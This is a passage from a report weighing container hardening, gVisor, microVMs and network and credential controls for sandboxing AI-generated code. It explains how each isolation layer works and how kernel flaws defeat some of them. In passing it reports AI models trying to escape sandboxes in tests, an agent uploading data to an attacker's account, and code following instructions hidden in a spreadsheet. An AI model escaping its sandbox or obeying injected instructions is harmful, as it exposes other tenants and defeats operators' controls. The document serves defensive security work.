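According to both Copy Fail tests, user namespaces protected the host, but Edera's *User Namespaces Are Not a Security Boundary* argues that they can make a shared host less safe. Edera sells isolation based on virtual machines, so it too has a product to promote, but it offers measurements.

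A process that creates a user namespace receives a full set of administrator's capabilities inside it. These capabilities have no force outside the namespace, but using them runs code in the host's kernel, much of which ordinary programs could not otherwise reach. Edera tried 40 kernel operations from an unprivileged container on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. The container could reach 8 of them without user namespaces and 27 with them. (Edera reports an increase of 262%, but these counts give about 240%.) The company also catalogued about 40 kernel CVEs from 2020 to 2025 that required a user namespace or were much easier to exploit with one. Eighteen were in nf_tables, the kernel's system for filtering network traffic. In September 2026, a reader of the mailing list at Openwall (2026) checked public exploits for 20 more Linux flaws and found that at least two create a user namespace.

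Kubernetes and Edera are mostly describing different uses of user namespaces. In the Kubernetes design, the operator places a container in a user namespace, while Edera measured what happens when code already inside a container creates one. An operator can adopt the Kubernetes design and still forbid code in the container from creating user namespaces. Docker's default seccomp profile blocks containers from creating them, and SELinux kept Fragnesia from using them on OpenShift. Ubuntu 26.04 restricts them through AppArmor, and the exploit for the July flaw described on Openwall did not work there until the tester turned that restriction off.

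Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* acknowledges that the security company Qualys found ways around the restriction. It also says that the older remedy, turning off user namespaces for all unprivileged users, broke too many applications to be more than an emergency measure.

Part of Edera's objection still applies even when containers cannot create their own namespaces. Kubernetes promotes user namespaces as a way to grant a pod capabilities such as network administration without endangering the host, and it relaxes some of its standard security checks for pods that use them. Each capability granted this way still lets the pod's code run more of the host's kernel. User namespaces are therefore a clear gain if the operator drops capabilities as strictly as before, but the gain is doubtful if the operator grants more capabilities because of them.

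There is little disagreement about kernel flaws. Kubernetes states that user namespaces are not effective against them and should be combined with seccomp. Edera calls the remapping of root "a meaningful defense" against flaws that depend on being root on the host. iximiuz Labs' *Are user namespaces good for your health?*, written by a practitioner with no association with Edera, likewise states that user namespaces help against operators' errors and runtime flaws but not against holes in the kernel.

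### Default settings and unknown programs

Much of the protection against kernel flaws therefore depends on seccomp, and Docker's default profile is broad. Andronchik and Lokhmakov count 361 system calls that the profile in Docker 29.5.2 allows unconditionally. An operator can write a narrower profile, but it is easy to get wrong. For instance, the database Redis makes extra system calls when it saves data to disk, so a profile based only on the calls it makes while idle would block some that it needs.

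Kang and colleagues built BEACON to automate the job. It runs a container many times with different settings and workloads, records the system calls and capabilities the container uses, and writes a profile from the results. The operator can adjust the balance between security and the risk of breaking something. These profiles protected 87% of containers on average against 45 known vulnerabilities, compared with 60% for profiles made by analysing a program's code without running it.

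The 87% figure does not apply to most AI sandboxes. Kang and colleagues left out general-purpose images such as Ubuntu and Python because they assumed that tightening them was not feasible. Such an image is a base for many applications, so there is no fixed set of system calls to learn. AI sandboxes often use this kind of image to run programs that nobody has seen before.

Supporters of hardening can answer that a service does not need an exact list, because it can block whatever data-analysis programs almost never use, as Docker did with io_uring. But operators may struggle to predict which feature will be vulnerable next. Hardly anyone had thought to block AF_ALG before Copy Fail, and Rickerd counts four related flaws in roughly 14 days, in several different parts of the kernel. Rickerd takes this as a reason to rely on overlapping defences instead of chasing each CVE.

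Hardening also fails if someone turns it off. Daytona, the runc-based product in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's comparison, always runs its containers in privileged mode, which disables seccomp and AppArmor. Rickerd says it is extremely common for organizations to let older applications run as root because the applications were never designed to run without root access.

Red Hat's *cve 2021 30465 mitigated by default in openshift* credits OpenShift's strict default rules with blocking a 2021 runc flaw. The company adds that administrators can relax those rules, and that other Kubernetes users could assemble the same protection from open-source parts. A new service for AI-generated code can do this more easily than most because it has no old applications to support. If the rules break a generated program, the model can often write another that works within them.

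### When its supporters would choose something stronger

Hardening makes the most sense when everything on the host belongs to one organization and an escape would expose little beyond what the code can already access. An example is a company that runs AI-written reporting code on its own sales data, in patched, unprivileged containers on a server that holds nothing more sensitive. Edera itself accepts that user namespaces might be a worthwhile trade-off with a single tenant.

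The case for hardened containers is weaker when tenants are mutually hostile, because one reachable kernel flaw then exposes people who never agreed to share the risk. The developer who ran the Podman test defends rootless containers, but says that GNOME will use them "at least for now" while it looks into giving each build job a temporary microVM. iximiuz Labs already uses microVMs for its online "playgrounds", where people practise on Linux systems, and still discourages users from putting sensitive data there.

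The same reasoning applies to a service whose tenants supply their own images, since the November 2025 runc attacks depended on how a container was set up. It also applies to a service whose programs need privileges that hardening would remove, and to an operator who cannot patch quickly. Hardening may stop programs from reaching a known flaw for a while, but an operator who leaves the kernel unpatched for months is relying on the seccomp profile to block whichever feature contains the flaw.

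## The case for gVisor

gVisor removes much of the guesswork from hardening, because each program calls gVisor's kernel instead of the host's. The filter that protects the host has to suit only gVisor's kernel, which is the same for every tenant, so it can be strict whatever the tenant runs.

gVisor's developers call this kernel the Sentry. They wrote it from scratch in the programming language Go, with its own versions of Linux's memory management, file systems, process control and networking. Code in the sandbox can use a Linux feature only if the developers have written a version of it.

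### Catching a system call

gVisor has two supported methods of catching system calls, and Systrap has been the default since mid-2023. Seccomp normally blocks calls, but Systrap uses it to divert them, as Bogomolov (2023), in *Releasing Systrap*, explains. When a program in the sandbox attempts a call, a seccomp filter in the host's kernel stops it and the kernel sends the program a signal. A small piece of gVisor's code in the same process responds by writing the details of the call into memory that it shares with the Sentry. The Sentry handles the call, and the program carries on as if Linux had answered.

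Sending a signal for every system call is slow, so Systrap avoids some signals on x86 processors. Programs often make system calls with the same seven-byte pair of instructions. Once Systrap has caught such a pair, it can overwrite it with a jump to code that contacts the Sentry directly. The filter still catches any call that doesn't take the jump.

The other method uses KVM, with the Sentry acting as both guest kernel and virtual machine monitor. The processor helps separate the Sentry from the program, but gVisor doesn't simulate hardware, and the sandbox remains a process on the host. gVisor's *Platform Guide* recommends KVM on a physical server and Systrap inside a VM. Using KVM inside a VM requires nested virtualization, which gVisor's *Changing Platforms* advises against in production because it performs poorly and has caused security problems.

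### Following a call to the host

The Sentry handles many system calls itself, without passing them to the host. When a program requests its process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own table, and the number does not identify a process on the host. When a program requests the kernel's log, the Sentry returns an invented one, with entries such as "Searching for needles in stacks".

Other calls need the host's help, such as a call from the shop owner's Python program to open a sales file that the service stores on the host and shares with the sandbox.

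1. Python asks to open the file by name. Systrap stops the call and passes it to the Sentry.
2. The Sentry looks for the name in its own record of the sandbox's folders.
3. The Sentry makes a new request to the host's kernel. It starts from an open reference to the shared folder, which a helper process called the Gofer has given it, and asks for the file inside.
4. A second seccomp filter, on the Sentry itself, checks this request. It allows the request only with an option that tells the host's kernel not to follow a symbolic link, a file that points to another location.
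5. The host's kernel opens the file and gives the Sentry a reference to it. The Sentry gives Python a file number of its own.

When Python reads the file, the Sentry may read from the host, but it builds that request itself. The tenant's code therefore cannot choose the exact arguments that reach the host's kernel, and many kernel attacks depend on choosing them.

The third step used to be stricter. Google first built the Gofer to reach its internal remote file systems, because it could not trust a sandbox with the credentials for them. In early versions the Gofer opened every file, and gVisor's developers wrote in 2019 that the Sentry "can't even open a file". They changed the default in 2023 because sending every file operation through the Gofer was slow. The Sentry gained the Gofer's power to override file permissions, and gVisor (2023) acknowledges that the change made the system depend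 more on Linux's own file isolation. According to gVisor's *Filesystem*, an operator can restore the old arrangement, which is slower. Another option is to pack the image into a single read-only file that the Sentry reads through memory, without file calls to the host.

gVisor handles networking the same way. Before the sandbox starts, gVisor gives the Sentry one socket that carries raw packets. The Sentry cannot open host sockets and manages connections in its own code, as gVisor's *Networking Guide* describes. Operators who want more speed can use the host's network code instead. According to a reply in the mailing-list thread *Gvisor and network=host*, code in the sandbox could then exploit any Linux flaw reachable through the extra system calls this option allows, but the sandbox's other protections would remain.

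The filter on the Sentry also stops it from starting other programs on the host, and the Sentry runs in a user namespace with few capabilities. The tenant's program can still start programs and open connections, because the Sentry implements both operations itself.

This arrangement explains why gVisor stopped Copy Fail. Im credits the separate kernel and the lack of a shared host page cache, but the separate kernel is the stronger reason. gVisor's developers note that a VM's guest keeps its own copy of file data, whereas the Sentry leaves many file operations to the host to save memory. Two sandboxes that use the same Python layer may therefore still share cached bytes. The attacker cannot use Copy Fail to alter them because the exploit needs an AF_ALG socket from the host's kernel, and the Sentry cannot normally create sockets there. A flaw in the file operations that the Sentry does request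 from the host could be more dangerous.

### Why its supporters prefer it

The first argument for gVisor is that it is written in Go, which prevents most of the memory errors that let attackers take over kernels written in C. gVisor's developers keep code that bypasses Go's memory protections in specially named files so that reviewers can find it. They also allow no C code in the Sentry and continuously test it with malformed input. However, Go does not prevent logic errors, such as the three November 2025 flaws in runc, which is also written in Go.

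Supporters also argue that an attacker must break two layers. Someone who takes over the Sentry still needs a flaw in the host's kernel that the Sentry's permitted calls can reach. The two kernels share no code, so the same bug is unlikely to be in both. This argument is weaker for sandboxes with a GPU, because gVisor relays GPU operations to the host's driver and the tenant's requests therefore reach more privileged code. The first NVIDIA toolkit flaw also bypassed the Sentry.

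gVisor can also be more convenient and cheaper than microVMs. Most cloud customers rent VMs, and many rented VMs cannot run other VMs inside them. gVisor works there because it needs no virtualization hardware. This was one reason the Chinese technology company Tencent chose it. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) says that microVMs would have required bare-metal servers, whereas gVisor runs in regular VMs at much lower cost. Some cloud providers do let customers run VMs inside rented VMs, so the bare-metal requirement is less absolute than the paper suggests.

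gVisor also fits into existing container systems. Its runtime, runsc, takes the place of runc, so an operator can keep using Docker or Kubernetes with the same images. A gVisor sandbox takes memory from the host as it needs it and gives it back afterwards, as an ordinary process does. A VM normally reserves memory in advance and has to boot a full kernel. The difference matters for AI agents, whose sandboxes may sit idle while the model decides what to do next or the user reads its answer.

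### Who runs AI-generated code on it

Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. The tasks include fixing bugs in real software projects, so the sandboxes have to install and test whatever those projects contain.

gVisor's list of users includes several services with a similar need. Modal, a cloud platform popular with AI developers, runs its customers' computing jobs on gVisor. Deductive AI uses disposable gVisor sandboxes for code written by its agents, with separate network isolation. Anthropic, which uses gVisor for code execution in claude.ai, calls it "dependable", along with the hypervisor and seccomp filters in its other products. The list also says that OpenAI uses gVisor for "some higher-risk tasks", such as code execution. OpenAI's documentation describes its Python sandbox as a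 virtual machine, but the two statements are compatible, since gVisor can run inside a VM and a company may use different sandboxes for different products.

### Programs that behave differently

Programs depend on a vast number of small Linux behaviours, and gVisor's developers accept that it will never reproduce them all. According to gVisor's *Applications*, a program in the sandbox cannot mount a disk in a common format such as ext4, run virtual machines through KVM or use most specialized hardware. io_uring is off by default. The developers say that most of the missing system calls have supported alternatives, and that programming languages usually use these automatically. They also run the test suites of Python, Java, Node.js, PHP and Go against each release. gVisor's compatibility list includes newer AI software, such as the coding agent Claude Code.

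Tencent's tests are stronger evidence because they used so many unfamiliar programs. Tan and colleagues ran 74,379 test cases under both runc and gVisor.

| System | Cases passed |
|---|---|
| runc | 86.78% |
| gVisor, before fixes | 85.18% |
| gVisor, after fixes | 86.91% |

About 13% of the cases failed even under runc, mostly because of unreliable tests or faulty setups, so someone who tested only gVisor would have blamed it for many failures it did not cause. One Android project's build failed repeatedly under gVisor, but it also failed in five of seven runs under runc. Two parts of the build conflicted over the same folder, and gVisor's slower system calls made the conflict more likely.

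Other failures came from gVisor itself. The terminal program tmux used 96.6% of a processor core under gVisor and almost none under runc, because the Sentry overwrote a value in the program's memory that Linux leaves unchanged. Tencent's engineers used AI agents to diagnose thousands of such differences, and gVisor has accepted more than ten of their fixes.

Although the totals are nearly equal, some failures remain. After the fixes, gVisor passed about 90 fewer cases than runc on three of the ten sets of tests and about 185 more on four others. gVisor is unlikely to run Linux programs better than Linux does, so many of those extra passes are probably due to chance or differences in set-up. Even so, 90 cases out of 74,379 is a small loss, and it would seldom matter for a service like the shop owner's.

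Adding kernel interfaces to gVisor lets it run more software, but each one also gives an attacker more of the Sentry's code to search for mistakes. An attacker cannot call a feature that gVisor omits or leaves turned off, such as io_uring. In September 2026, gVisor's developers announced support for systemd, the program that starts and manages services on most Linux systems, and they had to add several major kernel interfaces to make it work.

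### The host kernel and the single codebase

Critics point out that every gVisor sandbox on a server still depends on one host kernel. Northflank, a cloud platform, argues in *What is gVisor* that gVisor provides neither a dedicated guest kernel nor virtual hardware, and that microVMs offer a broader boundary against hostile tenants. Northflank still uses gVisor for GPU work where nested virtualization is unavailable. gVisor does differ from microVMs in lacking virtual hardware, but the claim that it lacks a guest kernel is debatable, because each sandbox has its own Sentry, which does a kernel's job.

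An attacker who takes over the Sentry controls a process on the host and can make any system call its filter allows, with any arguments, whereas one who takes over a VM's guest kernel is still inside the simulated computer. In this respect gVisor's isolation is weaker than a virtual machine's, though stronger than a container's. gVisor's own introduction for security researchers calls virtual machines "the gold standard of workload isolation".

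gVisor's developers reject the idea that virtualization hardware makes a system inherently safer. Code that emulates a VM's devices can be more complicated than a simple system call, and the host programs that support a VM often run without a sandbox. OSV's *CVE-2026-47243* (2026) describes one such case in Kata Containers, where a file-sharing service ran as root on the host without a filter and gave attackers a way out of the guest. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that gVisor's filter allows more host calls than Firecracker's, but that gVisor can reach fewer of the kernel features they considered risky.

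gVisor's dependence on one codebase is a harder objection to answer. An operator who loses confidence in Firecracker can move to another monitor and keep the same kind of isolation, but gVisor has no equivalent substitute. A serious mistake in the Sentry would affect every service that uses it. Google controlled the project until October 2026, when the developers announced its donation to CNCF. Although the donation makes gVisor less dependent on one company, and contributions from Tencent and Anthropic bring in more reviewers, its users still all rely on the same code.

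gVisor's list of published flaws gives only limited reassurance. In June 2026, the newest entry in releasealert.dev's *google/gvisor CVE History* was a 2025 flaw in runsc. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-2713* explains that it let unprivileged users read restricted files. Under the rules in gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting*, however, a flaw generally receives a CVE only if it crosses the sandbox's outer boundary. Taking over the Sentry does not count as an escape, because the second layer should still hold. The CVE list therefore doesn't show how often researchers have broken the first layer, which is what an operator would need to know to judge the two-layer argument.

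## The case for a virtual machine around each sandbox

Supporters of virtual machines expect attackers to take over a sandbox's kernel sooner or later, so they give each sandbox its own kernel and don't rely on it to protect anyone else. gVisor follows the same principle, but its kernel offers only the Linux features that its developers have rewritten, while a virtual machine runs Linux itself. In *Seven Years of Firecracker*, Brooker (2025) argues that this removes the trade-off between features and security that makes seccomp profiles so hard to write, so the guest kernel can leave every feature switched on. Brooker is an AWS engineer who co-wrote the 2020 paper on Firecracker.

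### How a microVM runs a program

Before Firecracker, most projects that put containers inside virtual machines used a monitor called QEMU. Agache and colleagues count more than 1.4 million lines of code in it and more than 40 simulated devices, including sound and video hardware that a script totalling sales doesn't need. Each simulated device is host code that processes input from the guest, so an attacker in the guest can search it for bugs.

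AWS built Firecracker by keeping KVM and replacing QEMU with about 50,000 lines of Rust, a language that, like Go, prevents most memory errors. Firecracker gives a guest a disk, a network card, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. The keyboard controller takes under 50 lines of code and the disk about 1,400. Firecracker could not start Windows without major changes, but a service that runs Python on Linux doesn't need Windows. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a warning about general-purpose virtual machines from the security company Trail of Bits: an off-the-shelf VM has too much attack surface to contain a capable agent, and even a display adds to it.

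Suppose a service runs the shop owner's Python program in Firecracker. The service starts one Firecracker process on the host for this sandbox and specifies the virtual machine's memory size, the kernel to load and the file on the host to use as the disk. Firecracker uses KVM to create the virtual machine. The guest kernel then boots and starts Python, and most of Python's instructions run directly on the processor.

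When Python opens the sales file, the guest kernel looks up the name in its own file system and finds the disk blocks that hold the contents. If the data isn't already in the guest's page cache, the guest kernel requests those blocks from the simulated disk. KVM notifies Firecracker, which reads the blocks from the disk file on the host and places them in the guest's memory.

Agache and colleagues offered guests a disk instead of a shared folder so that the host's kernel receives only requests to read parts of one large file. The kernel never handles the names, permissions and links inside that file, which a tenant's code could arrange in awkward ways. File systems are large and complicated, so keeping guests away from the host's file system protects a substantial part of the kernel.

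### Kata Containers

Firecracker runs virtual machines but does not manage containers. Kata Containers lets operators who already use Kubernetes keep packaging their programs as container images, and it runs each pod in a lightweight virtual machine. The containers in a pod share that machine's kernel, so different tenants need separate pods.

Red Hat (2026), which sells a version of Kata for OpenShift, gives another reason for a separate kernel. OpenShell, a tool that enforces rules on AI agents, runs a proxy and a supervisor on the same kernel as the agent's code. A page-cache attack like Copy Fail could therefore evade the rules and also alter the programs that enforce them. With Kata, a kernel attack inside the pod affects the guest's kernel, so it can't reach controls that run on the host.

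Kata's convenience features can add routes to the host. Sharing host folders with a pod requires a host service to pass files across, and the 2026 Kata flaw described earlier was in such a service. Two systems that both run code in a virtual machine may therefore expose quite different amounts of the host.

### What an attacker has to break

An attacker who starts as an ordinary user in the guest will usually try to take over the guest's kernel first, because it controls the simulated devices. This may be easy, as it is with Copy Fail in an unpatched guest. Lambda's designers planned for this by having every component outside the microVM treat the code inside as untrusted. The host exchanges requests and results with that code over an ordinary network connection, which avoids adding another device.

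From the guest's kernel, the attacker can look for a flaw in Firecracker itself, for instance in how it reads a malformed disk request. A serious one would let the attacker run code in the Firecracker process on the host. AWS wrote a program called the jailer for this possibility. Before the guest boots, the jailer does four things to the Firecracker process:

- It gives the process a root folder containing little besides Firecracker's own program file and this sandbox's disk.
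- It puts the process in separate process and network namespaces.
- It drops the process's privileges.
- It applies a seccomp filter. In 2020, before it grew to 55 system calls, the filter allowed 24, with checks on their arguments, and 30 device-control operations, mostly for KVM.

Container runtimes use the same Linux features, but the jailer can apply them more strictly because it confines one known program, as gVisor's filter does. To get further, the attacker would need to exploit a flaw in the host's kernel through the permitted system calls. Each Firecracker process serves a single virtual machine, so taking one over does not by itself expose another tenant.

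An attacker can reach the host more directly through KVM or another part of the host's kernel that serves the guest. A serious flaw there can give the attacker control of that kernel, and the jailer may not help because it confines only the monitor. KVM adds about 120,000 lines of code to Linux, and Firecracker also relies on Linux for scheduling, memory and networking. The Firecracker breakout of October 2026 went through the networking code.

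Agache and colleagues concede that this requires trusting more code than a smaller, purpose-built hypervisor would, but they prefer parts of Linux tested by years of heavy use. They cite a study in which only 3% of kernel bugs were in frequently used code, and say that in their experience the monitor mostly uses that code. Copy Fail fits this pattern, since few programs used AF_ALG. If the pattern holds, a virtual machine keeps tenants away from most of the host kernel's bugs, although one bug in the heavily used code could still expose every guest on the server.

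Not every microVM product has the jailer's layer of protection. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found a seccomp filter on all of Firecracker's threads (the parts of a process that can run at the same time) and on 32 of Cloud Hypervisor's 33. They found none on the 16 threads of the monitor in microsandbox, which is built on libkrun. An attacker who took over that monitor could try any of the host's system calls, much as in a container without a seccomp profile. Buyers should therefore ask what confines the monitor as well as whether there is a virtual machine.

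### Who recommends virtual machines

In the first version of Lambda, AWS trusted containers to separate one customer's programs from each other, but it always ran different customers' programs in different virtual machines. Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) attributes this choice to security, noting that containers give code direct access to some of the kernel's functions. In 2018, AWS began moving customers to Firecracker, which gave even programs belonging to the same customer separate kernels. AWS had a commercial reason to promote its own technology, but it also had much to lose if one customer's code reached another's.

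Government agencies have no such product to sell. *Mitigating Cloud Vulnerabilities* (2020), guidance from the US National Security Agency, rates containers as less secure than virtualization because they share a kernel, though it adds that cloud providers offer technologies to address this. Marchand and colleagues cite stricter advice from Britain's NCSC, which treats a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside it.

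The NCSC's interim advice on AI agents, from August 2026, leaves more to the operator's judgement. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes a scale that ranges from running an agent beside other programs with no isolation to giving it dedicated hardware. A virtual machine on a shared server would fall somewhere between. The agency asks organizations to decide how much risk they will accept, use several layers of isolation and check the configuration regularly, since an agent may find weaknesses in it. It also recommends separating the agent's environment from the supporting infrastructure and from the service that runs the model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Formal guidance will replace this advice.

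Companies that run agents have reached similar conclusions. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes how the company gives every agent harness (the program that carries out a model's commands) its own disposable virtual machine and never uses staff computers or shared hosts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends separating the sandbox's kernel from the host's with a microVM, Kata or a full virtual machine.

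Marchand and colleagues emphasize configuration, concluding that Docker can contain a capable agent only if it is set up carefully and correctly, because many common configurations fail when a model actively explores them. They also ran every test container inside a virtual machine, so that a model that escaped the container would still be confined. Their models were trying to escape, which is a harsher condition than most services face, but a service open to the public has to expect that some users will try too.

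The case for virtual machines gets stronger as more tenants share a server, because each added tenant increases both the chance that one is hostile and the number of people an attack could harm. If 200 sandboxes share a kernel, one hostile tenant with a working kernel exploit can threaten the other 199. Alex Zenla, the founder of Edera, which sells virtual machine isolation, says in LinuxInsider's *Edera Is Closing the GPU Security Gap for Autonomous AI* that with thousands of sessions at once, "every co-tenant becomes another attacker against the same kernel". This is an exaggeration, since most tenants attack nobody.

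### What each virtual machine should hold

A service that adopts virtual machines must still decide whether to give one to each customer, each session or each run of a program. Programs in the same virtual machine share its kernel, so this choice determines whom the isolation protects.

Giving each customer one virtual machine adds little overhead because the customer's programs can share it, but it is hard to decide who the customer is. Suppose the shop owner's AI assistant runs on a cloud provider's servers. The provider's customer is the company that makes the assistant, and the shop owner and a competitor are both users of that company's software. One virtual machine per customer would put the shop owner and the competitor in the same virtual machine.

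Lambda gives each function (a customer's uploaded program) its own microVMs, but data can still carry over from one request to the next. A microVM handles one request at a time and keeps the program in memory between requests, for up to 12 hours. Agache and colleagues illustrate this with a function that returns a number and adds one to it. Each request gets a higher number than the last because the variable survives between them. Similarly, a spreadsheet that one user's program leaves in a temporary folder could still be there when the next user's program runs.

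Brooker explains that AWS found this arrangement inadequate for AI agents, since one agent does many kinds of work for many people. AgentCore, a service AWS previewed in July 2025 for running agents, gives each session a separate microVM and destroys it when the session ends, after at most eight hours. Files and background programs are lost with the microVM, so if the agent needs to remember something for the next session, its developer has to save it through another service.

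Problems can still build up within a session. A program that follows instructions hidden in a supplier's spreadsheet could alter a Python library, and the shop owner's next request would use the altered copy. Passwords and keys can also accumulate, which is why NVIDIA recommends managing how long sandboxes last. A new virtual machine for every run would prevent this, but the model would lose its working files each time and have to reload the spreadsheet just to change the colour of a chart. For a conversation with one user, a machine per session is probably the better compromise, as long as the service starts a new machine after anything suspicious.

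#### Snapshots

Services that create many virtual machines can use snapshots to avoid booting each one from the beginning. Firecracker can save a running machine's memory, processor state and device state as a snapshot, and create any number of copies from it. Brooker describes how Aurora DSQL, an AWS database service, starts a database in a microVM, takes a snapshot and restores a copy when it needs another database. The copies share memory pages, and a copy that writes to a page gets its own version of it.

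A snapshot preserves everything in memory, including secrets, so if a service loads a password before taking a snapshot, every copy contains the password. Software also generates random numbers from a hidden state in memory, and two machines restored from the same snapshot begin with the same state. Unless something refreshes that state, both machines may generate the same secret key. Brooker notes that cloned machines need extra engineering to make random numbers work correctly.

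Sharing memory pages also conflicts with some of AWS's own advice. For public clouds, Agache and colleagues recommend against sharing files between guests and advise operators to turn off a Linux feature that merges identical memory pages. Both kinds of sharing can make timing attacks easier. The risk is limited in Brooker's example because the copies serve a single customer's database. A code-execution service that restored every tenant's sandbox from one Python snapshot would share pages between tenants. Sharing pages only among one tenant's machines would avoid this but use more memory.

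### Vercel Sandbox

The sandbox from Vercel, a cloud company for software developers, closely follows the NCSC's advice to put a container inside a hypervisor. According to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*, Vercel rents physical servers from AWS, gives each sandbox its own Firecracker microVM, and runs the code in a Linux container inside it. Vercel states that "the microVM, not the container, is the security boundary". A program that escapes from the container is still inside the microVM, which should hold no other tenant's data.

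The firewall runs on the host, outside the microVM. It intercepts outgoing connections and DNS lookups and checks them against the Vercel customer's rules. An attacker with full control of the guest can't switch the firewall off from there. The firewall can also add passwords to permitted requests as they leave, so the code never holds the passwords.

In this arrangement, the microVM and the firewall depend on the same host, so an attacker who broke through Firecracker and gained root on the server could probably disable the firewall too. CrowdStrike guards against this by putting its virtual machines on a restricted network with separate controls, so an agent that defeats every inner layer still has no general route to the internet.

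Vercel's chief executive announced a two-week, $1 million bounty programme in response to AI agents breaking out of test environments. The programme pays researchers for reaching the host, reaching or crashing another tenant's sandbox, or defeating the firewall, with up to $50,000 for a flaw that exposes another tenant's data. In an earlier trial, Vercel's technology chief had an open-weight model try to escape the sandbox. The model studied the guest's kernel and built a virtual machine to test its ideas, but didn't escape. One failed attempt by one model is weak evidence of safety. The bounty is a better test because many attackers can try different methods.

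### What the main services use

The table covers services that run code for AI systems, plus Lambda, whose design several of them build on. Most entries come from the companies' own documents or staff. The entry for Modal comes from gVisor's developers. The entries for E2B and Daytona come from Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests of versions that customers install themselves, so those two companies' hosted services may differ.

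| Service | Isolation | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Lambda | Firecracker microVMs, each for one function at a time | Agache and colleagues, 2020 |
| AWS AgentCore | Firecracker microVM for each session | Brooker, September 2025 |
| AWS Lambda MicroVMs | MicroVM for each sandbox | AWS, June 2026 |
| Vercel Sandbox | Container inside a Firecracker microVM | Vercel, quoted by ITPro, 2026 |
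| OpenAI Code Interpreter | Virtual machine, which OpenAI calls a container | OpenAI's current documentation |
| E2B | Firecracker microVM | Andronchik and Lokhmakov, May 2026 |
| claude.ai code execution | gVisor container, with files that last one session | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| Modal | gVisor | gVisor's current list of users |
| Daytona | runc container in privileged mode | Andronchik and Lokhmakov, May 2026 |

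Only Daytona lets the code call the host's kernel directly. The others are divided between gVisor and virtual machines. Anthropic's choice of gVisor for claude.ai is hard to dismiss as careless, because it describes the same concerns there as supporters of virtual machines do, protecting its infrastructure and keeping tenants apart. Its choice counts against their strongest claim, that a shared service needs a hardware boundary regardless of its other protections.

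### Short and harmless scripts

Most programs that an AI assistant writes are short, run for a few seconds and do nothing dangerous, so a separate kernel for each can seem wasteful. Adam the Automator, a website for system administrators, advises that operators don't need hardware isolation if their agents only run code they control.

Most AI services do not meet that condition, because the operator has not seen the program before it runs. The operator also cannot judge a script's safety by its length. The published Copy Fail exploit was one short Python script that would have looked much like the thousands of other small files on a busy service. A service cannot safely reserve its virtual machines for programs that look dangerous, because inspection will miss some hostile ones.

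Some language runtimes, such as Google's V8 for JavaScript, can keep many tenants' programs apart inside a single process, which is lighter than giving each program its own kernel or container. Agache and colleagues rejected this approach for Lambda because customers upload programs in any language, including compiled binaries, and because tenants in one process are harder to protect from timing attacks. An AI data-analysis tool has the first problem too, since Python's data libraries include a lot of compiled code. A service that only evaluated short JavaScript formulas might reasonably use this approach.

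The objection is strongest when a server holds only one company's data, and hardened containers may be enough there. On a shared server, it matters less whether a script is itself harmless, because even the shop owner's ten-line program needs protection from other users' code.

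## The case for securing networks and credentials first

A virtual machine keeps other tenants' code away from the shop owner's spreadsheet, but it does not limit what the shop owner's own sandbox can connect to. If the sandbox holds a password to the service's customer database, hostile code inside it can log in and copy the records without attacking any kernel. Many people who would secure networks and credentials first use virtual machines too, but they think most real losses come through a connection or a key that the operator supplied.

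### How the controls work

An egress allowlist lists the destinations a sandbox may contact. Operators usually enforce it with a proxy, a program that makes connections for other programs. When the Python program requests a web page, the request goes to the proxy, which fetches the page if the destination is on the list and returns an error if it isn't. Like Vercel's firewall, the proxy has to run outside the sandbox.

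The allowlist must also cover DNS, the system that turns domain names into network addresses. Code can send data out by hiding it in the names it looks up, because whoever runs the DNS server for a domain can see the lookups that reach it. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) describes this gap in Docker Sandboxes, Docker's product for running coding agents in microVMs. The product checked web requests against its allowlist but forwarded DNS lookups for any name.

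Even a complete list of allowed addresses can let data out through an address that many people use. Claude's upload to an attacker's account got through this way because the account shared an allowed address with other accounts. To block such uploads, the proxy would also have to check whose key the request carried.

An allowed service also has its own flaws and connections. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) points out that code which takes over an allowed service can reach whatever that service can reach. Code in a sandbox without internet access may therefore get online through a package store that is connected to the internet. GitLab advises operators to treat any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it faced the open internet. They should block the administrative functions that the code never needs and limit the service's own connections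 to the few sites it needs.

The proxy can also hold credentials, as Vercel's firewall does. If the shop owner's program needs figures from an online accounting service, it sends its request without the real key. The proxy checks that the request is going to the accounting service, then adds the key before forwarding it.

*人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*, a Japanese report by @IT on Docker's security advice, describes how Docker Sandboxes handles SSH keys, which developers use to log in to other machines. The keys stay outside the microVM, so hostile code inside can't copy them, but it can still request logins with them while it runs. Only the network rules limit where it can log in. The report also includes Docker's warning that blocking everything by default means little if the list of exceptions is long.

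Each key should therefore permit as little as possible and expire soon. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment at Stony Brook University in which Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis published 300 container images with decoy keys inside. In the first round of 100 images, strangers' bots tried more than half of the AWS keys within a minute. Unrestricted OpenAI and Anthropic keys lost their entire balances. In the second round, the researchers restricted some of these keys, and nobody spent anything with those.

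A cloud metadata service can give sandboxed code credentials that the operator never meant it to have. Programs on a rented cloud machine can use the service, through a local network address, to get information about the machine, including temporary credentials for the provider's other services. This saves developers from storing passwords on the machine, but a tenant's code in a container can often request the credentials too, and then act with the machine's permissions. Operators should block sandboxes from reaching the address, even if the sandbox runs in a virtual machine, because the guest's requests may still reach it through the host's network.

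Separate networks and accounts limit the damage when another control fails. Each tenant gets a separate storage account and a network with no route to other tenants' sandboxes or to internal services. A stolen key to the shop owner's storage then opens only the shop owner's files.

### What researchers found on shared platforms

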